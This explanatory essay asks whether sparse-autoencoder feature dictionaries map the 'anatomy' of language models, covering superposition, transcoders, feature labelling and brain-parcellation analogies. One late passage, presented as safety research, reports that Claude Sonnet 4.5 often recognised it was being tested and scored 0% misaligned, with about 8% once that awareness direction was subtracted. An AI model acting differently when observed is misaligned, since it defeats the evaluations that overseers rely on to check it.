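# Do Activation-Based Feature Dictionaries Map the Anatomy of Language Models?

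## What a language model is made of and how a feature dictionary is built

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions in a language model's internal activity, each with a rule for when the direction counts as active. Researchers learn the directions from recordings of this activity as the model processes ordinary text. They describe each direction by the passages that make it active, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or court citations. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Some researchers arrange the entries into maps and call the result an atlas, a connectome or the anatomy of the model. Whether those words fit depends a good deal on how the dictionary is made and on what the model contained beforehand.

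### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers still mostly picture a transformer the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

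The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head takes information from the residual stream at one token and writes it into the residual stream at another. The MLP part works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by that result, to the stream. Many newer models use a gated design in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so it has two sets of input weights. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

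Training sets all the weights, meaning the input and output weights of the neurons and the matrices of the attention heads, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from these weights while it processes a particular input. A neuron is therefore a permanent part of the model, but its activation changes with the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 217th number in the residual stream is therefore no more special than any other direction, and anyone looking for meaningful directions there has to find them another way. Individual neurons are special, because the nonlinear step acts on each of them separately.

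### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons would be the natural entries for a catalogue of the model if each one had a single job, but often they have several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups.

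The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. If each feature gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions, then whenever one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. This interference reduces accuracy, but only a little when features are sparse, because two rare features are seldom active at the same time.

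Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in tiny networks. One network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rare, networks of this kind represented extra ones at other angles and used the nonlinear step at the output to filter out the interference. The researchers knew the true features because they had built them into the synthetic data. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and the researchers said it was very unclear which of their findings carry over.

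A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to the first two features alike, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although no features are in superposition. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides newer evidence that neurons are a better basis for interpretation than the field has assumed.

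### Training a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, features are directions in activation space, but we can't tell which ones from the architecture alone. To find candidates, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second neural network with a single hidden layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group at Anthropic both did this on small models in 2023. Researchers have since changed some details of the method but kept its basic outline.

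Researchers first collect activations by running the language model over a large body of text and saving the activation vector at one chosen place, token by token. Bricken and colleagues saved 8 billion vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes separate autoencoders trained on three places in every layer of the Gemma 3 models: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output, and the residual stream after the MLP.

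Next, the encoder turns each saved vector into a list of feature activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $x$ is the saved vector of $n$ numbers. $W_{enc}$ is a matrix with $n$ columns and $M$ rows, one for each feature, and $M$ is usually many times larger than $n$. Multiplying row $i$ by $x$ gives a number that is large when $x$ points in the same direction as that row. $b_{enc}$ is a list of $M$ constants that shift these numbers up or down. The result $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ feature activations, none of them negative.

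The function $\sigma$ switches some features off. The 2023 papers used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, zeroes every number below a threshold that the autoencoder learns separately for each feature.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few features still active:

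$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The matrix $W_{dec}$ has $n$ rows and $M$ columns. Column $i$, written $d_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, and the columns together are the dictionary. The vector $b_{dec}$ contains $n$ constants that the decoder adds for every input. The rebuilt vector is $\hat{x}$.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of constants, over a great many saved vectors, to make this quantity small:

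$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. $S$ is the sparsity term. In the 2023 papers it is the sum of the feature activations, and in the basic form of the Gemma Scope 2 loss it is the number of active features. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much $S$ counts in the loss. (TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, so it doesn't need $S$.) When $S$ is the sum of the activations, an autoencoder could reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before adding them up.

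An invented example with $n = 2$ and $M = 3$ can be worked by hand. All the constants are zero, and the three directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder's rows are the same three vectors, and every feature has a threshold of 4.5. The saved activation is $x = (3.2, 3.9)$.

- Encoding gives 3.2 for the first feature, 3.9 for the second, and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04 for the third.
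- Only the third passes the threshold, so $f(x) = (0, 0, 5.04)$.
- Decoding gives $\hat{x}$ = 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.024, 4.032).
- The squared error is 0.176² + 0.132², about 0.048. With one active feature and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.148.

With thresholds of 3, 3 and 6 instead, the first two features stay on at 3.2 and 3.9, the third turns off, and the reconstruction is perfect. But two features are active, so the loss is 0.2, and on this vector training would favour the first arrangement. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 changes the losses to about 0.058 for the first arrangement and 0.02 for the second, so training would favour the second. Whether the dictionary represents this activation with one feature or two therefore depends on the $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, even when the activation and the model stay the same.

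Real dictionaries are much bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Reported reconstruction scores are often much higher for later dictionaries, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a high score can hide a lot of error.

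### What belongs to which network

The encoder and decoder belong to the second network, the autoencoder. The language model's weights don't include $W_{enc}$ or $W_{dec}$, and the model doesn't run either of them when it answers a prompt, so deleting the autoencoder leaves the model's output exactly the same. A list of features is therefore not a list of the model's parts in the sense that a list of neurons or attention heads is.

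The autoencoder's training also doesn't use the model's weights. In the standard recipe, the autoencoder receives only saved vectors, and the loss doesn't measure what the model does with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because they could then use the features' effects on the model's output as an independent test of the features. Some newer dictionaries depart slightly from this recipe. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few so that the model's predictions would also stay close to the original when the rebuilt vector replaced the real one.

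A second network can find directions that the first one really uses, just as a curve fitted to a planet's positions can match its orbit, so the features aren't necessarily artefacts. Bricken's group asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They didn't take a side, but they thought that finding similar features in different models was some evidence that features are more than a convenient description.

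### Transcoders

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, $y$, through a few active features. The encoder equation is unchanged, the decoder produces a prediction $\hat{y}$, and the error term becomes $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$. The transcoder therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a vector at one point. Researchers like transcoders for tracing how features affect one another, because the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear once the attention patterns are held fixed. Some versions include a skip connection, an extra matrix $W_{skip}$ that carries the input straight to the output, so the features don't have to model the linear part of the layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a per-layer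 transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder also learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all the MLPs downstream. Both kinds are separate networks with their own weights, and neither contains the MLP's own neurons.

### How a feature gets its label

Each feature in a trained dictionary starts as an unnamed column of numbers, and people name it by looking at the text that activates it. For example, many of the 20 strongest examples for feature 31,164,353 in Templeton's largest dictionary are passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is called the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. This kind of name is an activation label, a description based on the inputs that most strongly activate a feature or neuron.

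Dictionaries can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023. It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and reported that GPT-4 still explained neurons less well than people did. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to large dictionaries in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and its autoencoder. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern. One feature's passages included the term "regression" and phrases about being forced to retreat and wanting to circle back. Its label described prepositions and verbs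 of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were specific but missed much of what else activated it. Labels based on passages spread evenly over the whole range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to be informative.

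To score a label, researchers test whether it predicts activity on other text. There are several ways:

- In simulation, a language model reads the label and guesses how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.
- In detection, the model gets whole passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places.

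Paulo and colleagues prefer tests that include plenty of inactive text, because less than 0.01% of the relevant passages activate a given feature. Differences between fuzzing and detection scores can also be useful, because a label that names the right words but the wrong contexts tends to score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

The scores vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues reported simulation scores for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The features were in arbitrary order, so these five weren't chosen for their high scores. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a label with no predictive value would score.

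All three tests concern when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by what later layers do with them. Paulo's group found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of input. For such features, they added an intervention score, which measures how much easier the label is to guess from the model's text when the feature is altered.

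### The dictionaries in use in 2026

Most researchers download dictionaries rather than train their own, and the public ones cover models whose weights are also public. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has autoencoders and transcoders for every layer. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and a few residual-stream dictionaries have up to a million. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the Google DeepMind team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

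The other large recent release is Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a set of TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each autoencoder has 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which either 50 or 100 are active at a time. The team left activations with extremely large norms out of the training data to keep training stable. There is more choice among transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open ones on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

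Researchers already describe these releases with metaphors. Google DeepMind (2025) likens Gemma Scope 2 to a microscope. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, plot the 16,384 labelled features of an earlier Gemma Scope dictionary on a plane, colour them by cluster, and have a language model name the clusters. They call the result a global feature map of the model being studied. A large share of the map is about programming and code, which they attribute to the training data.

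## What calling it neuroanatomy would claim

"Global feature map" is a fairly modest name, and comparing Gemma Scope 2 to a microscope implies little about what researchers will see through it. "Neuroanatomy" is a stronger word, because an anatomy textbook lists the parts of a body and their connections, and its readers assume that the parts would be there even if nobody had looked. People who use the word for a map of features may be making a claim that strong or a much weaker one, and the evidence they need depends on which they mean.

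### Responses, effects and parts

Suppose a dictionary contains a feature labelled "French text". A researcher who puts it on a map could be making any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

- The response claim is that the feature is active on French text and mostly inactive on other text.
- The effect claim is that changing the feature changes the model's output, for example by making it answer in French.
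- The structural claim is that the feature is one of the model's parts, and that the lines joining it to other features are connections in the model.

Recordings are enough for the response claim, provided that the label also predicts activity on text not used to write it. But a good label doesn't make the feature a part of the model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the field's long-term hopes, gives an example from image-recognition networks. These networks reliably contain a dog-head detector. The layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A researcher who trains a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) on one of those earlier layers will therefore find a "dog detector" there, even if the layer is better described as having only snout, fur and eye detectors.

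A sparse autoencoder isn't trained to look for concepts chosen in advance, such as dogs, so it avoids the most obvious form of this mistake. It can still make a related one, because the sparsity term favours using a single feature for things that often occur together, as in the two-number example above, where one diagonal direction replaced two others.

Testing the effect claim requires interventions. Researchers can ablate a unit, which means removing its contribution to see what changes, or steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the activations. They also need to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the output. Even a clean effect doesn't identify a part. If adding one direction makes the model write French and adding another makes it write formally, adding their sum may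 well produce formal French, but hardly anyone would count the sum as a third part.

Evidence for the structural claim has to come from the architecture and the weights. Co-activation, meaning that two features are active on the same inputs, doesn't show that they are connected. Two neurons in the same MLP layer can both be active on every French passage, but they run in parallel, so neither feeds into the other within a single pass through the model. A map that joined them would show a connection that the model doesn't have. Virtual weights avoid this problem because they are connection strengths that researchers compute from the model's weights.

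A map is structural only if this kind of evidence supports both its units and its connections. A map of responses or effects is functional. In mixed cases, the features come from recordings and the connections between them come from weights. The structural evidence then supports the connections but doesn't show that they link the right units. A map can also be structural without describing function, since a complete wiring diagram of a model's neurons would be correct even if nobody knew what any neuron responded to.

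### Where the comparison with anatomy came from

The comparison to anatomy predates the feature dictionaries of 2023. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) described interpretability as a kind of "anatomy of neural networks" and likened most of their earlier work, on single neurons and the links between them, to studying "tiny little veins". They asked whether networks also have anything like a heart or a respiratory system.

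Their evidence came from image-recognition networks. Some of these have layers split into branches, which are groups of neurons that can't exchange information until a later layer joins them. The designers of one such network, AlexNet, split its first two layers so they could train it on two processors. After training, one branch of the first layer contained black-and-white edge detectors and the other contained detectors for broad patches of colour. The same division appeared when people retrained AlexNet, including on a different collection of photographs.

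In another network, InceptionV1, one layer has 256 neurons, 32 of them in its smallest branch. All nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour were in that branch. If each detector had an independent one-in-eight chance of being there, the probability of all nine being there would be (1/8)⁹, or about one in 134 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with a fifth of that layer's neurons.

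Voss and colleagues then looked for the same organisation in layers without branches. To see which neurons tend to connect to the same neurons, they took the sizes of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated neurons that detect colour from those that detect black and white. The second appeared to be frequency, roughly how fine the detail is that a neuron detects.

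The first anatomy of this kind was largely structural. Its units were the network's own neurons, grouped by architecture or weights. The researchers used responses mainly to name the neurons, at least beyond the first layer, where they generated images that strongly activate a neuron and looked at the results. They hesitated to claim explicit parallels with neuroscience.

Olah, a co-author, quoted the anatomy passage in his 2023 note. He thought language models probably have similar large-scale organisation, but superposition hides it. If researchers could undo the superposition, he expected the organisation to emerge from the network's "connectome" (neuroscientists' term for a wiring diagram), as long as features connect more closely to related features than to unrelated ones. He called the ideas in the note extremely speculative. Both he and Voss's group were looking for organisation in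 the weights that connect features, but a dictionary on its own supplies only the features.

Dictionaries can still help with the original question. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) returned to the later layers of InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons had made specialisation hard to see, and reported examples in several branches. Autoencoders were used to find the features, but the branches were part of the network itself. Anatomical vocabulary has meanwhile spread to published atlases and connectomes of language models, and to Ng's "LLM Neuroanatomy", which is about whole layers.

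### How neuroscientists divided the brain

Neuroscientists have been trying for more than a century to divide the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas. The most famous division is Korbinian Brodmann's, from the early twentieth century, which he based on the cell structure of brain tissue. *A tutorial and tool for exploring feature similarity gradients with MRI data* describes his areas as an attempt to find regions where that structure is locally uniform.

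Anatomists who studied brain tissue divided the human cortex into very different numbers of areas. *Unimodal primary sensory cortices are directly connected by long-range horizontal projections*, a study of rats, lists their counts: 8 for Bailey and von Bonin, 14 for Campbell, 44 for Brodmann, 54 for von Economo and Koskinas, and more than 200 for Oskar and Cécile Vogt, who also studied the arrangement of nerve fibres coated in a fatty substance called myelin. A structural method can therefore be just as unrepeatable as a functional one, which is relevant when critics of feature dictionaries cite the weights as more reliable evidence.

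Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) later let researchers find places in the brain that become more active while a living person does a task. At first they looked up these places on a three-dimensional version of Brodmann's map. This version soon proved too imprecise for the purpose (Nieuwenhuys and Glasser, 2024, *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*).

The recordings could mislead people too. In 2009 a team put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Their analysis, a standard one at the time, tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) retells the story as a warning to its own field. It adds that research groups have reached different results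 from the same brain data and the same question.

Even reliable recordings of brain activity don't always give the same borders as tissue. Some areas that look uniform under the microscope contain many functional regions, and some functional regions cover several kinds of tissue. According to *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field*, neuroscientists first defined and located the frontal eye field and the inferior frontal junction, two areas at the front of the brain, in humans with scans of brain activity, and examined their cell structure only afterwards.

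Researchers can also draw borders between brain areas by their wiring. *Connectivity Fingerprints* describes how each frontal area of the macaque brain has a distinctive pattern of connections, which suggests putting a border wherever the pattern changes abruptly. In living humans, researchers can estimate the routes of nerve fibres with diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water. They can also use "functional connectivity", which, despite its name, measures how closely activity in two places rises and falls together, not the fibres between them. Its nearest equivalent in a language model is therefore co-activation.

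In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) combined several of these methods in one map. They averaged scans from 210 healthy young adults and measured the whole cortex's thickness, myelin content, activity in seven tasks, and functional connectivity at rest. An algorithm found the places where each measurement changes sharply. Two neuroanatomists then drew a border where at least two independent measurements changed together, the change appeared in roughly the same place in both hemispheres, and it wasn't an artefact of the scanning. The differences across the border also had to be large and statistically significant.

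Glasser and colleagues identified 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. One area, 55b, has less myelin than the tissue on three sides of it, becomes strongly active when people listen to stories, and has different functional connections from its neighbours. They acknowledged that testing borders on the same data that produced them is circular, so they repeated the analysis on another 210 people. In this second group, 96% of the borders showed a large difference in at least two of the four kinds of measurement. A program they trained to recognise the areas detected 96.6% of them in new people.

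Functional connectivity at rest was the most useful measurement for telling areas apart, followed by activity in tasks, myelin, and thickness. The rules required two measurements to agree, but neither had to be about tissue. Someone who rejects a feature map merely because it relies on activity is therefore applying a stricter standard than many brain anatomists apply to their own maps.

Agreement between methods hasn't ended the argument, though. In 2024 Nieuwenhuys and Glasser compared the 2016 map with one based on the Vogt school's studies of myelin. Both maps have 180 areas per hemisphere, but the two researchers found 61 matches, some of which paired one area with several. Only two matches were in the temporal lobe. They concluded that a universal map of the human cortex still doesn't exist.

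Dictionary features also lack the physical tissue that allows cortical areas to be checked independently. Glasser and colleagues used activity to draw borders on the cortex, but other people can examine the tissue within those borders, such as area 55b, with a microscope. For a dictionary feature, the recordings that show when it is active are the same kind of data that the autoencoder used to create it. To make a comparable independent check, researchers would first have to decide what counts as the tissue of a language model.

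### What survives when someone rewrites the weights

The location of a model's numbers in computer memory doesn't help identify its anatomy, because moving them doesn't change what the model computes. A better test is to rewrite the weights in ways that leave every output the same, and to count as structure only what survives. The residual stream's coordinates fail this test, as Elhage and colleagues observed, and a toy model with a two-number stream shows why.

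A token enters as the vector $x = (2, 1)$. A single neuron has input weights $w = (1, 1)$, so its weighted sum is 3, which the nonlinear step leaves unchanged because it is positive. The neuron's output vector is $v = (1, 0)$, so it adds (3, 0) and the stream becomes (5, 1). The model scores two possible next tokens, A and B, using the weights (1, 0) and (0, 2). A scores 5 and B scores 2.

Now turn every one of these vectors by about 53 degrees, with the rotation matrix

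$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

- The token's vector becomes (0.4, 2.2) and the neuron's input weights become (−0.2, 1.4). The weighted sum is −0.08 + 3.08 = 3, as before.
- The output vector becomes (0.6, 0.8). The neuron adds (1.8, 2.4), and the stream becomes (2.2, 4.6).
- The scoring weights become (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, 1.2). A scores 1.32 + 3.68 = 5 and B scores −3.52 + 5.52 = 2.

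The stream contains different numbers at every step, and the output is the same. This works for any vectors in any number of dimensions, because a rotation matrix multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w^{\top}R^{\top}R\,x = w\cdot x$$

The coordinates therefore don't mark fixed places in the model, even though a few sometimes have unusually large values in trained models. A rotated copy of the model could spread those values over many coordinates and still produce the same outputs.

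In most real models, the argument needs a condition, because the model normalises the stream before each part reads it. It usually divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Rotation doesn't affect the division, which depends only on the vector's length, but the scales can make the neuron's sum change. Leaving out the division, which is the same in every version, scales of 2 and 1 turn the original vector (2, 1) into (4, 1), and the neuron's sum is 5. After the rotation, the same scales turn (0.4, 2.2) into (0.8, 2.2), and the sum is 2.92.

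This can be fixed by multiplying the scales into the input weights before rotating, which turns (1, 1) into (2, 1). The sum is then 5 in both versions. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so that subtraction must first be built into the weights that write to the stream. The normalisation that remains after these changes must therefore depend only on the length of the vector.

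Rotating neurons, by contrast, can change what a layer computes. Suppose two neurons in a layer have weighted sums of 3 and −1. The nonlinear step sets the negative sum to zero, leaving (3, 0). Rotating the sums first gives (2.6, 1.8). Both are positive, so the step leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). No fixed change to the output weights will correct this for all inputs. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the layer's output, as long as each keeps its own input and output weights. With this simple kind of neuron, doubling the input weights and halving the output weights doesn't change the output either.

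In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah says a layer has a "privileged basis" when its nonlinear step favours the neurons' own directions in this way. But the order of the neurons is still arbitrary, so neuron 500 isn't a neighbour of neuron 501. Voss and colleagues similarly observed that in ordinary layers, a given feature is as likely to be in any one neuron as in any other.

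The rotation also preserves the connections between neurons. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has input weights (2, 3). The first neuron writes along (1, 0), so the strength of their direct connection is (1, 0) · (2, 3) = 2. After the rotation, it is still (0.6, 0.8) · (−1.2, 3.4) = −0.72 + 2.72 = 2. So the closest thing to tissue in a language model is the sequence of layers, the heads and neurons in each layer, and the strengths of the connections between them. Attention heads are included because each one computes its own pattern of which tokens to read from.

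This doesn't rule out features, because if someone rotates the whole model and a feature's direction along with it, all of the feature's relations to the weights stay the same. But this is true of every direction in the stream, including an arbitrary mixture of "French text" and "court citations". A researcher who says that some directions are parts of the model therefore has to find something in the weights that distinguishes them from the rest.

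### Whether the word fits

On the strict view, anatomy means parts and connections, so a map of a model should start from its neurons, heads and weights. A good argument for this comes from Olah's comparison of a neural network to a compiled computer program, in which the weights are like the code and the activations are like the contents of memory while the program runs. The code is a finite description that covers every possible input, but a catalogue of memory contents will miss anything that appears only on kinds of input nobody ran.

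The strict view's main practical disadvantage is that neurons are usually thought too tangled to be worth mapping, but Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% are in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. He also says that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he offers his broader conclusion as a working hypothesis.

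Others would accept functional anatomy as anatomy, and there is historical precedent for doing so. *The Comparative Neurology of Neocortical Gyration and the Quest for Functional Specialization* recounts that Brodmann, the Vogts and their contemporaries treated structure and function as one subject, and assumed that differences in tissue reflected differences in what the tissue does. Researchers also found the frontal eye field by its activity and examined its structure later. Superposition, where it occurs, strengthens the case, because the units that matter would then be spread across neurons and a list of neurons would miss them. Olah suggests that features might be the things a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. He also points out that understanding what a weight does requires understanding the activations on either side of it.

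This is a legitimate use of the word, but only if the evidence meets the standards brain anatomists accept. Glasser and colleagues wanted independent measurements to agree, and they checked the borders they drew between brain areas in people whose scans they hadn't used to draw them. The equivalent for a dictionary would be features that reappear when someone retrains it on other text, have the effects their labels suggest, and fit the model's weights. A feature with only a good label would be more like a bright spot on a single fMRI scan. Even with all the other evidence, "functional map" would be a clearer name, since most readers will take "neuroanatomy" to mean parts and wiring.

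Another option is to set aside the word "neuroanatomy" and ask what a map is useful for. The strongest support for this approach comes from the recent priorities of two leading interpretability teams, although neither was writing about anatomy. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which have an objective result that also indicates progress towards the real goal.

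One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but afterwards they couldn't say what a given improvement meant. They learned far more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They still found dictionaries useful for discovering things they hadn't expected.

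They also describe a success at Anthropic that required no map. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0%, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants better ways to monitor their activations directly. Another is that the team needs to find out why Claude has misbehaved in particular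 incidents.

For work like this, a label that reliably predicts activity, or a direction with a known effect, may be enough. But the distinction between functional and structural maps still matters, because the two kinds are useful for different things. A monitor can work well with a direction that isn't a part of the model in any interesting sense. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no other route to some dangerous behavior, even on untested inputs, needs to know the model's parts and how they connect.

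## Checking whether the features belong to the model or to its data

The text that researchers use to train a dictionary has patterns, and many of them appear in the model's activations whether or not the model uses them. An accurately labelled feature could therefore reflect a pattern in English or in web pages that the model doesn't use.

In January 2025, Chughtai and Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this worry into a general argument. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help explain the statistical structure of the activations at a particular layer. One way to define them precisely is as the parts of the decomposition that describes each layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the ones "the model's own computations make use of". To define these precisely, Chughtai and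 Bushnaq imagine a graph of the whole model, with a node for each feature and a line from each feature to any later feature it helps compute. The features of the model are those that make this graph as simple as possible, with few lines and separate modules for separate jobs.

They claim that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. The claim covers sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. It also covers interpreting neurons only by their activations, because later layers don't necessarily use a neuron's activity in the way suggested by the passages that activate it most.

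### Patterns that the model doesn't use

In their simplest example, a model computes something from two numbers, x and y. Every point (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. Suppose the curve is y = x² and the model adds the numbers, so it returns 2, 6 and 12 for (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). An autoencoder could reconstruct these points well by using a different feature for each stretch of the curve, and "points near (2, 4)" would be an accurate label for one of those features. But the model would add 3 and 0 in the same way as 3 and 9, so the curve is a property of the data rather than the model.

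Chughtai and Bushnaq expect language models to be full of such cases, because real text contains far more relationships than a finite model can learn to use. If they are right, explaining everything in a model's activations could be harder than explaining how the model works.

An autoencoder can also go wrong when later layers use everything in the activations. Suppose that a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. Each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A dictionary of four features can then reconstruct all four objects perfectly in two ways:

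- With the separate features "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", two features are active for each object.
- With the combined features "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", only one is.

The reconstruction error is zero either way. If the sparsity term counts active features, the loss is 2λ for the separate features and λ for the combined ones. The combined features therefore have the lower loss at every positive λ, whereas in the earlier two-number example the better arrangement depended on λ. The autoencoder learns "blue square" as one feature, although nothing later in the model uses it as a unit.

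A dictionary doesn't always learn combined features such as "blue square". Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 combined features but only 20 separate ones, so a dictionary with limited space might learn the separate ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that autoencoders sometimes do this, but they object that one layer's activations can't show which version the model uses. Another model might use "blue square" as a single feature, and the separate features would then be the wrong description of that model.

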